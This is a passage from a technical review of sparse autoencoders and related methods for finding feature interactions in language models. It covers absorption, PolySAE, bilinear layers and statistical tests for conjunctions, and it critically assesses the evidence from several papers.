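A compound latent also affects when the latents for its individual features activate. If a latent along u + v reconstructs both features, the latents for u and v have to be inactive, or the reconstruction would count each feature twice. A negative encoder weight can prevent this. For example, a latent that computes ReLU(A − B) is active for A alone but not when A and B are both present at strength 1.

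This is how the feature absorption described earlier arises. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reproduced it with four artificial features. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. The researchers then made one feature, present on 5% of inputs, appear only alongside another that was present on 25%. The SAE learned one latent that fired for the common feature only when the rare one was absent, and another whose direction was the sum of the two. The researchers also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

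In an SAE for the model Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it was inactive on the token "short", where a latent specific to that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had only about a fifth of the main latent's similarity to a probe for "starts with S", but it was about five times as active as the main latent usually is, so it contributed a similar amount of the signal. Ablating the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's tendency to name the right first letter, but ablating it after removing the probe's direction from it had no significant effect. The network therefore still represented "starts with S" on this token, through the "short" latent rather than the main one.

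Absorption can reverse the result of a co-occurrence analysis. In the artificial example, φ is about +0.40 between the two features but about −0.11 between the two latents that should represent them, because these latents are never active together.

Similarly, if an SAE has a latent for chemistry requests from self-described teachers, an auditor who searches for inputs that activate both the "chemistry" and "teacher" latents may find nothing. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

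Absorption does not seem to be the only reason latents become inactive when concepts are combined. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tests whether a noun's latents stay active when adjectives are added, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Across 200 nouns with one to five added adjectives each, typically 20–60% of the latents active on the noun alone became inactive. SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed similar losses.

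Some of the lost latents had been active in earlier layers. Many had scores near zero on the noun, so the usual cause was a missing signal rather than a strong opposing one. Sufficiently wide SAEs trained on artificial data kept the latents of both parts. The losses may come from the SAEs, or the network itself may represent a noun differently in context, but in either case a phrase's latents are not simply its words' latents combined.

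### Too few active latents

An SAE can also learn misleading compounds when too few latents are active. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested SAEs on five artificial features, each present 40% of the time, so that an average input had two. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an average of two active latents per input recovered all five features. With an average of 1.8, training moved away from the correct solution even when it started there, and the latents for the other four features each picked up part of the first feature's direction. When the correlations were negative, these latents picked up a negative component of that direction.

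Such a latent can be active when only its main feature is present, so it is not a conjunction. But the angle between the directions suggests a shared component, and a meta-SAE could list the correlated feature as one of the latent's parts. A researcher could then easily mistake a correlation in the training data for a combination that the network represents.

An SAE that mixes features can still have a lower reconstruction error than one with the correct features. In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allowed only five active latents. The trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true directions had an error of 4.88, so choosing the SAE with the lower error would select the wrong dictionary. Allowing too many active latents also mixed features, but more latents stayed correct than when too few were allowed.

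On a set of more than 100 probing tasks, SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B did best with around 200 active latents. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100. The Qwen Team's SAEs, with 50 or 100, may therefore be too sparse, although the best number probably varies between models and layers.

### What is lost

An additive dictionary loses four kinds of information that a search for conjunctions needs:

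- **The link from a compound to its parts.** A latent for "blue square" has no recorded connection to "blue" or "square". PolySAE adds product terms partly to supply this link.
- **The difference between composition and coincidence.** Frequent co-occurrence can produce a latent along u + v even if the network only adds the features. If the network also stores the conjunction along a new direction with strength 0.2, the best compound latent has a similarity of 0.99 with the first one. The two cases look nearly the same.
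- **Rare conjunctions.** With a penalty of 0.05, a latent for a pair that occurs on one token in 10,000 saves only as much as a latent for a missing feature that occurs on one token in 190,000. The pair may never get a latent.
- **Joint effects on later layers.** The SAE reconstructs activations at one point in the network, so it does not show whether two features interact in their effect on the output.

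Even a single latent's effects are hard to infer from what activates it, so a latent that looks specific in a co-occurrence analysis may still have broad effects. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) finds that each latent corresponds to at most one concept, but that steering one generally affects many.

Defenders of SAEs can reply that a large enough dictionary has room for both parts and compounds. Clarke provides some support for this, finding that clusters of co-occurring latents became smaller and less common as SAEs grew wider. A wider dictionary can also include latents for rarer combinations. Once a conjunction has its own latent, an auditor can read the examples that activate the latent, monitor it and try suppressing it. That could be enough for an auditor who wants to find one dangerous combination.

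But an SAE with room for the parts may not use them. In the colour-and-shape example, a dictionary with 15 latents could hold all six parts and all nine combinations. If every input is a coloured shape, the nine combination latents reconstruct every input with the lowest loss, and the other six are never active. If colours sometimes appear without shapes, the colour latents remain useful, but absorption can make them activate only on those inputs.

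The fuller dictionary would also score worse on common measures of quality. If all the basic directions are at right angles, each direction's highest similarity to any other averages 0 for the six parts, 0.5 for the nine combinations and 0.71 for all 15 together. A researcher who selects SAEs for low "composition" would therefore reject the dictionary that represents both parts and combinations.

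Enlarging the dictionary is not a general solution, because the number of feature combinations grows too quickly. A million latents could cover every pair among about 1,400 features, or every triple among about 180. Larger dictionaries are also harder to reproduce. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two training runs share a smaller fraction of their latents as the dictionary grows. Across nine SAEs for the model Pythia-160M, about 35% of latents appeared in only one, and latents that were rarely active were more likely to be found in a single run. A latent for a rare conjunction may therefore appear in one run and not in the next.

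## Autoencoders with interaction terms

A dictionary can't include a latent for every combination of features, so some researchers use latents for the individual features and add terms that multiply their activations. If the latents for "star" and "coffee" have activations f₁ and f₂, the product f₁f₂ is zero unless both are active, and the autoencoder can give that product its own direction. This links the combination to its parts, which an additive decoder cannot do.

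### How PolySAE works

PolySAE keeps the encoder of a standard SAE, so each latent still comes from a linear reading of the activation vector. The decoder has two extra terms:

x̂ = c + sum of fᵢdᵢ + λ₂ × (sum of fᵢfⱼbᵢⱼ) + λ₃ × (sum of fᵢfⱼfₖgᵢⱼₖ)

Here bᵢⱼ is the direction for a pair of latents, gᵢⱼₖ is the direction for a triple, and λ₂ and λ₃ are learned scalars. If both scalars are zero, PolySAE is a standard SAE.

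A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs and 730 billion triples, far too many to learn a separate direction for each. PolySAE avoids this in three steps:

1. It computes a short list of weighted sums of the activations, pᵣ = f₁U₁ᵣ + f₂U₂ᵣ + …, using one matrix of weights U.
2. It squares some of these sums for the quadratic term and cubes them for the cubic term. For GPT-2 Small, it uses 64 sums for each.
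3. It multiplies each square or cube by a learned output direction and adds up the results.

The linear term uses the same matrix U, and training keeps its columns orthogonal. For GPT-2 Small, the extra terms add about 3% to the number of parameters and 20% to the training time.

The pair terms come from expanding the squares. Suppose there is one weighted sum, with weights of ⅔ for "star", ⅔ for "coffee" and ⅓ for "tea", and its output direction q stands for a brand. If "star" and "coffee" are both active at strength 1, the sum is 4/3 and its square is 16/9. Of this, 4/9 comes from "star" alone, 4/9 from "coffee" alone and 8/9 from their product. In general, the contribution of a pair is

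2λ₂fᵢfⱼ × (Uᵢ₁Uⱼ₁q₁ + Uᵢ₂Uⱼ₂q₂ + …)

For a triple, the formula multiplies three weights instead of two, uses the cubic term's output directions, and replaces 2λ₂ with 6λ₃. A researcher can therefore compute the direction for any pair or triple from the trained weights, without running the language model.

The expansion also produces squares of single latents, so a latent's contribution is no longer proportional to its strength. The cubic term includes products such as fᵢ²fⱼ, which involve only two latents. Part of PolySAE's "third-order" term is therefore a pairwise interaction, and bᵢⱼ alone does not give the full interaction contrast for a pair.

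### Better latents, similar reconstruction

Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAEs and standard SAEs on four language models, with three sparsity rules for each and 64 active latents per token. They compared the latents on six classification tasks, such as identifying the programming language of a piece of code. For each task, they picked the latent whose average activation differed most between classes and trained a classifier on it alone.

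PolySAE raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 8 percentage points. The gain was smallest for the largest model. It also shrank for some models when the classifier could use five latents:

| Language model | F1 gain, one latent | F1 gain, five latents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11.7 | 4.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.3 | 0.3 |

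Reconstruction error was slightly higher than the standard SAE's in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in three and the same in two. The F1 scores are good evidence that training with a polynomial decoder helps the encoder learn more useful latents, at least in small models. They do not show that any particular product term is meaningful, because they measure only the latents.

There is even less evidence about the cubic term. The published ablations vary the factorization, the right-angle constraint and the number of weighted sums, but none removes the cubic term while keeping the quadratic one, so it is unclear whether three-way products contribute to the gains. Using more than 64 sums did not reduce the error on GPT-2 Small. Koromilas and colleagues take this as a sign that interactions have a simple structure, but it could also mean that the product terms do little for reconstruction.

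The best evidence for three-way products is a set of selected examples. In one, latents for the ending "-ing", the stock market and investment are all active on "Investing.com". The examples are plausible, but Koromilas and colleagues found them by looking at texts where strongly weighted latents were active together, and such texts will usually seem to combine the latents' topics.

They also compared each pair's interaction weight with how often its latents were active together in a million web texts. The correlation was only 0.06, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of a standard SAE's activations. They conclude that the product terms capture composition rather than mere co-occurrence.

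The comparison is uneven because covariance measures how activations vary together, so it is almost certain to track co-occurrence, whereas the interaction weights come from the decoder alone. A PolySAE with random decoder weights should also have a correlation near zero. The low correlation therefore rules out co-occurrence as the explanation for the weights, but it is not evidence that they capture real interactions between features.

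### Modelling what an SAE leaves out

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that part of an SAE's reconstruction error encodes how features combine. To test this, Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the SAE's error from its latents.

The second model is a neural version of a factorization machine, a method for modelling interactions among many sparse variables. It gives each latent a vector vᵢ of 300 numbers. Two latents interact through the entry-by-entry product of their vectors, so there is no need for a separate parameter for each pair. The sum over all pairs also has a shortcut, with the squares again taken entry by entry:

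sum of fᵢfⱼvᵢvⱼ over all pairs = ½ × [(sum of fᵢvᵢ)² − sum of (fᵢvᵢ)²]

The subtraction removes the squares of single latents, which PolySAE keeps. A small neural network then turns the 300 results into a correction. The network's nonlinear step can mix the products further, and Claflin acknowledges that the method does not separate interactions of different orders.

The factorization machine also has a linear part. Together the linear and nonlinear parts reduced the error by 23.4%, but the nonlinear part accounted for only 4.5% of the size of the correction. The linear part's contribution is not evidence of interactions. By Claflin's formulas, it takes the same latents as input as the SAE's decoder, so the two add up to a single linear decoder, which a standard SAE could in principle have learned. Some of the linear part's gain may also come from the set-up, because the comparison kept only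 the 250 most active latents and a linear correction can partly make up for the missing ones.

Claflin then trained the SAE and the factorization machine together, and the error fell from 0.275 for a standard SAE to 0.162 (a 41.3% reduction). This figure again combines the effects of the linear and nonlinear parts. To separate them, Claflin replaced the language model's activations with reconstructions and measured how far its output probabilities moved from the originals. The linear part alone reduced this divergence by 50.9%, the nonlinear part alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%.

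Claflin emphasizes that the nonlinear part achieves about a sixth of the total improvement with only 3% of the parameters. But adding it to the linear part gains just one percentage point. Claflin also notes this overlap and suggests that most of the computation may be low-order.

### The test of formality and emotion

To find out whether the nonlinear part affects behaviour, Claflin trained another SAE, with 7,500 latents, on vectors inside it. Google's Gemini generated test inputs for a two-by-two design crossing formality (formal or informal) with emotion (emotional or neutral), and Claflin looked for the latents whose activation differed most across the four conditions. Latent 4022 differed most (p = 2.85 × 10⁻⁹).

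Claflin then fixed this latent at several values and measured the effect on the model's scores for four sets of words:

| | Low emotion | High emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | "perhaps", "therefore", "consequently" | "profoundly", "devastated", "extraordinary" |
| Casual | "yeah", "basically", "whatever" | "totally", "literally", "absolutely" |

The effects were not additive across the table (p = 0.027 for the interaction). A latent that did not respond to the four conditions showed no such interaction, and neither did changes to the linear part.

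The choice from 7,500 latents does not by itself invalidate the result, because the selection used activations and the first p-value remains significant after multiplication by 7,500. If Claflin had instead tested every latent's effect on the words and reported the best, p = 0.027 would mean nothing, since about 200 latents would reach that value by chance. The second test's p-value is much less robust to correction. Claflin also describes latent 2020 as having weaker interaction effects than 4022, and if that comparison used the same word test, correcting for two tests would raise the p-value to 0.054. Similar p-values at other fixed values of latent 4022 add little evidence, since they come from the same latent and words.

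A more basic problem with the design is that formality and emotion in the final test are properties of the output words, not two internal features that Claflin switched on and off. Suppose latent 4022 promotes emphatic casual words, and raising it enough adds 1 to the scores of "totally", "literally" and "absolutely" and nothing to the scores of the other word sets. The interaction contrast across the table is then 1, even though the network has not multiplied anything. This fits the reported effect, which came mainly from the casual, emotional words.

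The control with the linear part makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because a different linear latent might well have produced the same pattern. It is also unclear what latent 4022 represents. The inputs that most strongly activated latents of this kind were mostly punctuation and words like "that".

### Layers whose interactions are in the weights

If the network itself is built from products, researchers do not have to infer the interactions from reconstructions. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied language models and image classifiers with bilinear layers, in which each neuron multiplies two linear readings of its input:

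neuron output = (w·x) × (v·x)

This is a SwiGLU neuron without the smoothed ReLU. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) credits Lee Sharkey with suggesting in 2023 that layers of these neurons would be easier to interpret. In language models, these layers perform only slightly worse than SwiGLU layers.

For any direction in the layer's output, a symmetric matrix Q contains the coefficient of every product of two input entries, so the output along that direction is xᵀQx. Suppose two input features have directions dᵢ and dⱼ. Writing out the four cells of the interaction contrast, everything cancels except

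contrast = 2 × dᵢᵀQdⱼ

This value does not depend on which other features are present, so there is no need to choose a background. All three-way differences are also zero, so a table of pairs fully describes the interactions in a single bilinear layer.

Pearce and colleagues illustrate this with a six-layer model trained on children's stories. An output latent in one layer promotes positive words such as "good" after a negation such as "not". Its coefficients are large for products of a negation latent with a latent that promotes negative words, and close to zero for the square of either, so the output latent needs both.

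Two linear readings of the input account for much of this computation. If s is the strength of the negative sentiment and n the strength of the negation, the readings are roughly s + n and s − n. The layer squares both and subtracts:

(s + n)² − (s − n)² = 4sn

The two squares are equal and cancel when only sentiment is present, but not when both features are. The score from these two readings had a correlation of 0.66 with the latent's actual activation, rising to 0.76 at large values. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but across three language models, two readings were enough to approximate most output latents with a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the latent was active.

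The causal evidence comes from image classifiers. Patterns constructed using only the weights of a model that recognizes handwritten digits made the model misread other digits as a 3. These patterns reduced accuracy much more than randomly rearranged versions did.

The main limitation is that the method is exact only for bilinear layers, and most current language models use SwiGLU. It also covers only one layer at a time, but two bilinear layers in a row can multiply four features together. The features still have to come from an SAE or some other source.

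### Products in the encoder

Bilinear autoencoders apply the same mathematics to the activations of an ordinary language model. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) introduced latents that are quadratic functions of the activation vector. Any weighted sum of these latents is also a quadratic function of that vector, so researchers can analyse combinations of latents from the weights alone. Bilinear autoencoders multiply linear projections of the activation vector, whereas PolySAE multiplies sparse latents.

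*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins et al., 2026) compares three versions of a bilinear autoencoder on the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. Latents that square a single reading gave the worst reconstruction, latents that combine a few squares did better, and unrestricted quadratic latents did best. The autoencoder reconstructs the products of the activation vector's entries instead of the entries themselves, so it cannot distinguish a vector from its negative.

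The sum of two squared readings, which Dooms and colleagues describe as a conjunction detector, does not detect a conjunction by the definition used here. If features A and B lie at right angles, the sum is 0 when neither is present, 1 when only one is, and 2 when both are, so the interaction contrast is zero. This is the free conjunction from earlier, with squares in place of linear readings. Only a difference of squares, like the one in the negation circuit, gives the product of A and B.

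*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) describes KronSAE, an autoencoder that uses a product to enforce a conjunction. KronSAE first computes a set of "pre-latents". Each final latent has two of these as parents, with scores u and v, and its activation is √(uv) if both scores are positive and zero otherwise. A group with four pre-latents on each side produces 16 latents from 8 pre-latents, so the encoder computes half as many scores as it would if it scored each latent directly.

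Every KronSAE latent is an AND of its parent pre-latents, but these parents are often not recognizable features. Kurochkin and colleagues found that pre-latents could respond to several unrelated things and were much harder to interpret than the final latents. A final latent for a simple concept may just be the overlap between two ambiguous parents. The encoder's design imposes the AND, and would do so even on activations from a network that only added its features. The design does seem to help with absorption, which was generally lower than in standard SAEs.

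### Does the network multiply these features?

Work on PolySAE, Claflin's model and bilinear autoencoders suggests that product terms show how a network combines features. Better reconstruction would not establish this, because a product term can also stand in for a feature missing from the dictionary.

Suppose a network has a feature C that it looks up directly from a word, as it might for "Starbucks". The dictionary has latents for A and B but none for C. In the training texts, C is present in 90% of the cases where A and B are both active, and absent otherwise. Without a product term, leaving out C produces an average squared error of 0.9 in the cases where A and B are both active. If the decoder adds 0.9 times C's direction in those cases, the error falls to 0.09. The product term removes 90% of the error even though nothing in the network responds to the combination of A and B.

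The correlation of 0.06 does not address this possibility because it reflects how often A and B occur together, not how well the pair predicts C.

A low-rank model has a further problem with attribution because it builds all its interactions from a few shared sums. In the earlier example, the sum that gives "star" and "coffee" a strength of 8/9 along the brand direction also gives 4/9 to "star" and "tea", and 4/9 to "coffee" and "tea". The model assigns these values because "tea" has a weight in the same sum, even if no text ever linked tea to the brand.

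The quadratic term needs a difference of squares, which takes two sums, to represent one pair without affecting others. With 64 sums, it can do this for at most 32 pairs that have no latents in common. The directions for all 134 million pairs in the GPT-2 Small dictionary depend on only about 1.1 million numbers, many of which the linear term also uses. The cubic term is even more limited, since no choice of weights can make it isolate the product of three latents when the columns of U are orthogonal, as they are here.

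Sharing can be appropriate, since the ending "-ers", for example, combines with many word stems in a similar way. Koromilas and colleagues designed PolySAE to favour such reusable patterns. But a large weight for one pair may be a side effect of fitting other pairs, which could especially mislead an auditor who ranks all pairs by weight. Side effects on pairs that rarely occur would also lower the correlation between weights and co-occurrence.

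Dooms and colleagues compared bilinear autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty. The spaces they captured agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar, but individual latents agreed by only 15–50%. These results suggest that researchers could agree on which part of the activations has quadratic structure but disagree about which latents account for it.

Koromilas and colleagues offer steering as causal evidence. For each of 27 compound concepts, with 12 prompts each, they added the directions of two latents to a middle layer of GPT-2 Small as it generated text. They report a mean rank improvement of 41.5 for PolySAE's directions. With latents for "Canada" and "oil", PolySAE's directions led the model to name the target, the Keystone XL pipeline. The standard SAE's directions led it to name the Trans Mountain pipeline, which also carries Canadian oil. Some of the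 selected successes match their targets more loosely. For "dragon" and "steel", the target was "Iron", but the model wrote about an enemy called the "Grim Reaper".

These experiments do not test the interaction terms, because Koromilas and colleagues added the two latents' own directions, dᵢ + dⱼ, and not the pair direction bᵢⱼ. The results show that PolySAE's individual latents can be better for steering. They may also show that GPT-2's later layers can form a compound from the sum of its parts. To test bᵢⱼ, a researcher could remove the pair's contribution from texts where both latents are active, then check whether the model stops treating the text as about the compound. Dooms and colleagues leave causal ablations of their latents to future work.

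Ma and colleagues provide more direct evidence that pairs matter, using ordinary SAEs. They removed different subsets of a prompt's 16 selected latents and fitted a model to the language model's output instead of its activations. Each of the 120 possible pairs had its own coefficient, so no shared sum could spread credit across pairs. Adding these pair terms raised the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of subsets from 0.978 to 0.996, on average across 18 settings. In a steering experiment with harder questions, the correlation rose from 0.587 to 0.779. Interactions therefore seem to matter little when removing latents on simple tasks, but considerably more when combining steering directions. However, these joint effects on the output can occur without a conjunctive feature.

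## Testing whether a given set of features interacts

Pairwise terms that improve predictions on average do not show that any particular pair interacts. To test whether a target (a neuron, a latent or the model's output) responds to a specific combination of features, such as "chemistry" and "teacher", a researcher can record how the target behaves on ordinary text, or switch the features on and off and measure the effect. These approaches have different weaknesses and sometimes give opposite results.

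### Counting activations

The simplest test needs only counts. The researcher sorts tokens into eight cells, according to whether feature A, feature B and the target C are active. A log-linear model then describes the expected count n in each cell:

log n = u + u₁A + u₂B + u₃C + u₁₂AB + u₁₃AC + u₂₃BC + u₁₂₃ABC

A, B and the target C each equal 1 if active and 0 if not. The term u₁₂ accounts for A and B occurring together, and u₁₃ and u₂₃ account for each feature's own association with the target. The three-way term, u₁₂₃, is the interaction contrast of the target's log-odds. It is zero if A multiplies the odds that the target is active by the same factor whether or not B is active.

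To test this term, the researcher fits the model without it and compares the fitted counts E with the observed counts O:

G² = 2 × (sum of O × log(O/E) over the eight cells)

If the three-way term is zero and there are enough independent tokens, this likelihood-ratio statistic exceeds 3.84 5% of the time. With three candidate features and a target, the table has 16 cells, and we test whether the four-way term is zero.

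The table below applies the test to three imaginary targets, with 1,000 tokens for each combination of A and B. It also gives the rate ratio and the odds ratio. The rate ratio is rate(both) × rate(neither) / (rate(A only) × rate(B only)), which is 1 if the effects multiply. The odds ratio uses the same formula with odds in place of rates. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives these formulas for medical treatments.

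| Target active with neither, A only, B only, both | Additive contrast | Rate ratio | Odds ratio | G² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 4%, 5%, 20% | +12 points | 1 | 1.15 | 0.13 |
| 1%, 3%, 4%, 60% | +54 points | 5 | 11.8 | 26 |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% | +100 points | undefined | undefined | 0 |

The last row is a perfect conjunction, yet G² is zero because separate effects on the log-odds can fit it as closely as we like. For example, log-odds of −30, −10, −10 and +10 are exactly additive and correspond to probabilities of almost 0, 0, 0 and 1. The S-shaped curve that converts log-odds to probabilities acts as the threshold, as it does when a probe reads a conjunction from two separate directions.

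The log-linear test also handles nearly perfect conjunctions poorly. Suppose each group has 1,000 tokens, and the target is active on 990 tokens with both features but on only one token in each of the other three groups. G² is then about 19, but it falls to almost zero without the single activation in the "neither" group. The test therefore works best on noisy targets, and a researcher should always look at the four rates as well.

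Rare features seldom occur together. If A and B are independent and each is active on 0.3% of tokens, only about nine tokens in a million have both. The 3.84 threshold becomes unreliable when many expected counts are below 5, so the researcher has to seek out tokens with both features. This does not bias the test, because u₁₂ absorbs the change in how often A and B occur together. Oversampling tokens on which the target is active changes the additive contrast but not the odds ratio, because it multiplies the odds in all four groups by the same factor.

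### The answer depends on the scale

In the first row of the table, A multiplies the target's rate by 4, B by 5, and both together by 20, so the features don't interact on a multiplicative scale. But they do interact on an additive scale, where the contrast is 12 percentage points, about 7.5 standard errors from zero. For the second target, the features interact on either scale, because multiplying their separate effects predicts a rate of only 12% with both features, and the actual rate is 60%.

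The 12 points in the first case follow from the multiplication, because 1% × (4 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 12%. If two features each raise the rate and their effects multiply, their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves this for risk factors in medicine, and also for effects that more than multiply. A positive additive contrast is therefore the weaker of the two findings.

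*Interpretation of interaction* (2007), a review of the statistics, calls an interaction removable if changing the outcome's scale can make the effects additive. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives an example with 1,000 simulated data points, in which the logarithm of the outcome is the sum of two variables and noise. Regressing the outcome itself on the two variables and their product gives a significant interaction, but regressing its logarithm on them gives an interaction of −0.018 (p = 0.57).

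Some interactions cannot be removed by any increasing change of scale. In XOR, A raises the response without B and lowers it with B, and no such change can make the two effects equal. The same is true if A has no effect without B but some effect with it, as when a target is active on 1% of tokens in the first three groups and 30% in the fourth. If the rates are instead 1%, 3%, 4% and 60%, someone could invent an increasing scale on which the effects add, although they do not add on any of the usual scales.

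Medical researchers have argued for decades about the right scale for measuring interaction. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (Thompson and Zhao, 2023) reports that epidemiologists now agree that biological interaction means a departure from additivity. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) instead defines "no interaction" separately for differences in probability, log-risks and log-odds.

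For a neuron or latent, the activation is a sensible scale because later layers take weighted sums of activations. For a model's output, logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) are usually better. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) reports that most effects of replacing internal activations are additive in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and suppress them elsewhere. The researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results.

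### Regression with a product term

Counts discard the strength of each activation. A regression can keep it:

y = β₀ + β₁A + β₂B + β₁₂AB + error

If A and B are either on or off, β₁₂ equals the interaction contrast. If y is also on or off and the regression is logistic, β₁₂ is the three-way term of the log-linear model.

Graded activations make β₁₂ harder to interpret. Suppose the response is A² and does not depend on B. If A and B are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the regression still gives β₁₂ = 0.8, because the product AB partly stands in for A². Adding A² and B² to the regression removes this error. But not every interaction has the form of a product, and a target that activates only when both features pass a threshold does not.

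Cui, Marttinen and Kaski (2019), in *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks*, measure interactions without assuming their shape. They train a neural network to predict the outcome, then measure how much the slope with respect to one feature changes as the other feature changes. Averaging the absolute value of this change over all data points counts noise as interaction, while averaging first and then taking the absolute value lets positive and negative interactions cancel. As a compromise, they divide the data into clusters and average the change within each cluster before taking the absolute value. Their features are mostly model inputs, but they also apply the method to features in deeper layers of an image classifier.

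### Interaction information

Information theory provides a measure that doesn't depend on the scale of the response. The mutual information I(A; C) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about C. Interaction information is the change in this number once B is known:

interaction information = I(A; C, given B) − I(A; C)

Some writers subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the sign. Even with a fixed convention, the sign is hard to interpret. If A and B are independent and each is present half the time, the value is +1 bit for XOR and +0.19 bits for AND. If A, B and C are always equal, it is −1 bit, because once B is known A adds nothing. Positive values come from information that only the combination provides (synergy), and negative values from information that both features provide (redundancy).

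Synergy and redundancy can cancel in the interaction information. Suppose features A and B are both present a third of the time, both absent a third of the time, and each present alone a sixth of the time. If C is active exactly when both are present, I(A; C) and I(A; C | B) are both 0.459 bits, so the interaction information is zero even though C is a perfect conjunction. If A and B were more strongly correlated, it would be negative.

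*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives this ambiguity as a reason to use partial information decomposition, which reports redundancy, synergy and each feature's unique information as separate non-negative amounts. Ordinary information theory does not determine these amounts, so the researcher has to add a definition of redundancy, as *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) explains. Two researchers with the same counts may report different amounts of synergy if they use different definitions.

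### Tokens from one document are not independent

All of these tests overstate the strength of the evidence if we count each token as an independent observation. A document about chemistry may activate a chemistry latent hundreds of times, and whatever else is unusual about that document affects all those tokens.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this persistence in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B by tracking how long activation vectors stayed unusually well aligned with a latent's direction after it became active. The alignment faded more slowly in natural documents than in sequences made of sentences from different documents. Earlier activations also helped reconstruct later vectors, but only when both came from the same document. Standard SAEs do not model this because their training objective treats latents as independent over time, as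 *Priors in Time* (2025) points out. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead assumes that tokens from one sequence share similar high-level latents.

The effect on a test can be large. Suppose the 4,000 tokens for the second target in the table come from 40 documents, with 100 tokens each. A and B describe whole documents, so all the tokens of a document fall in the same group. If the correlation in the target's activity between tokens of the same document is 0.1, the variance of each group's rate is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times what it would be with independent tokens. The 4,000 tokens are then equivalent to about 367 independent ones, and the corrected G² is roughly 2.4 instead of 26, which is no longer significant.

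The researcher can allow for this by resampling whole documents. They draw 40 documents from the original 40 with replacement, keep all the tokens of each, and recompute the interaction contrast. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give a 95% confidence interval.

A permutation test takes more care. Shuffling the target's activations among documents destroys the separate effects of A and B along with any interaction, so it tests whether the features matter at all. To test the interaction alone, the researcher can:

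1. fit the regression without the product term and record each token's residual, the difference between its actual and fitted value
2. choose +1 or −1 at random for each document and multiply all its residuals by that number
3. add the residuals back to the fitted values and refit the regression with the product term

Repeating the last two steps shows how large β₁₂ becomes by chance when there are separate effects but no interaction. The method needs a reasonable number of documents, because five documents give only 32 sign patterns. Near-copies of a document should count as one document, and so should prompts from one template. A researcher who tests many candidate sets also has to correct for the number of tests.

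### Removing features and measuring the result

Even with correct error bars, observed activations show only an association. Ma and colleagues developed SAE Additivity Residuals (SAR) to measure interactions by intervention. For each prompt, they select the 16 most active latents at one layer and token. They keep a subset of these latents, called a coalition, and subtract the contributions of the other selected latents, leaving the rest of the activation vector unchanged. They then run the remaining layers and record a response, such as the difference between the logits for the correct and incorrect verb.

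There are 65,536 possible coalitions. Ma and colleagues sample 384 per prompt, keeping each latent with probability 0.5, then fit models to 256 and test them on the other 128. The first-order model has 17 coefficients, one for each latent and a constant. The pairwise model adds 120, one for each pair. The residual at order r is

SARᵣ = (mean squared error of the best model up to order r) / (variance of the response)

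With this sampling, the exact residual is the share of variance in Walsh–Fourier coefficients above order r.

The 18 main settings combine three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) with six tasks, including copying a name, recalling a fact and comparing numbers. The median first-order residual ranged from 1.5% to 8.2%, so adding up separate effects explained most of the variation. Pairs accounted for about 83% of this residual when Mistral recalled facts, but only 28% when Gemma compared numbers. Pair terms improved the ranking of unseen coalitions in every setting.

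The rotated directions described earlier are a good control because they preserve the latents' total contribution. When each piece is kept half the time, they also preserve the mean and covariance of the altered activation vectors. Larger interventions therefore cannot explain why the rotated directions had larger residuals in all 18 settings. The margin varied. When Mistral compared numbers, the residual was 6.5% with the original latents and 6.6% with the rotated directions, and the original latents did better on only 54% of prompts. The control shows that the choice of directions matters, but it does not show that each latent is a feature the network uses.

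Interactions mattered more in Ma and colleagues' steering experiment. They tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each for a different layer, on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. Pair terms raised the ranking correlation to 0.779 and reduced the residual from 0.642 to 0.389.

### What the remaining 0.389 contains

The 38.9% of variance that the pairwise model leaves unexplained on new combinations includes both true interactions among three or more directions and fitting error. The fitting error arises because the researchers estimated the model's coefficients from a limited number of combinations.

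A standard approximation helps to separate them. If the higher-order part behaves like random noise, fitting P coefficients to M coalitions multiplies the residual by about M/(M − P). Ma and colleagues report the pairwise residual for four values of M in their main experiments, where P is 137:

| Coalitions used for fitting | Reported residual | M/(M − 137) | Residual divided by this factor |
|---|---|---|---|
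| 160 | 3.07% | 6.96 | 0.44% |
| 192 | 1.52% | 3.49 | 0.43% |
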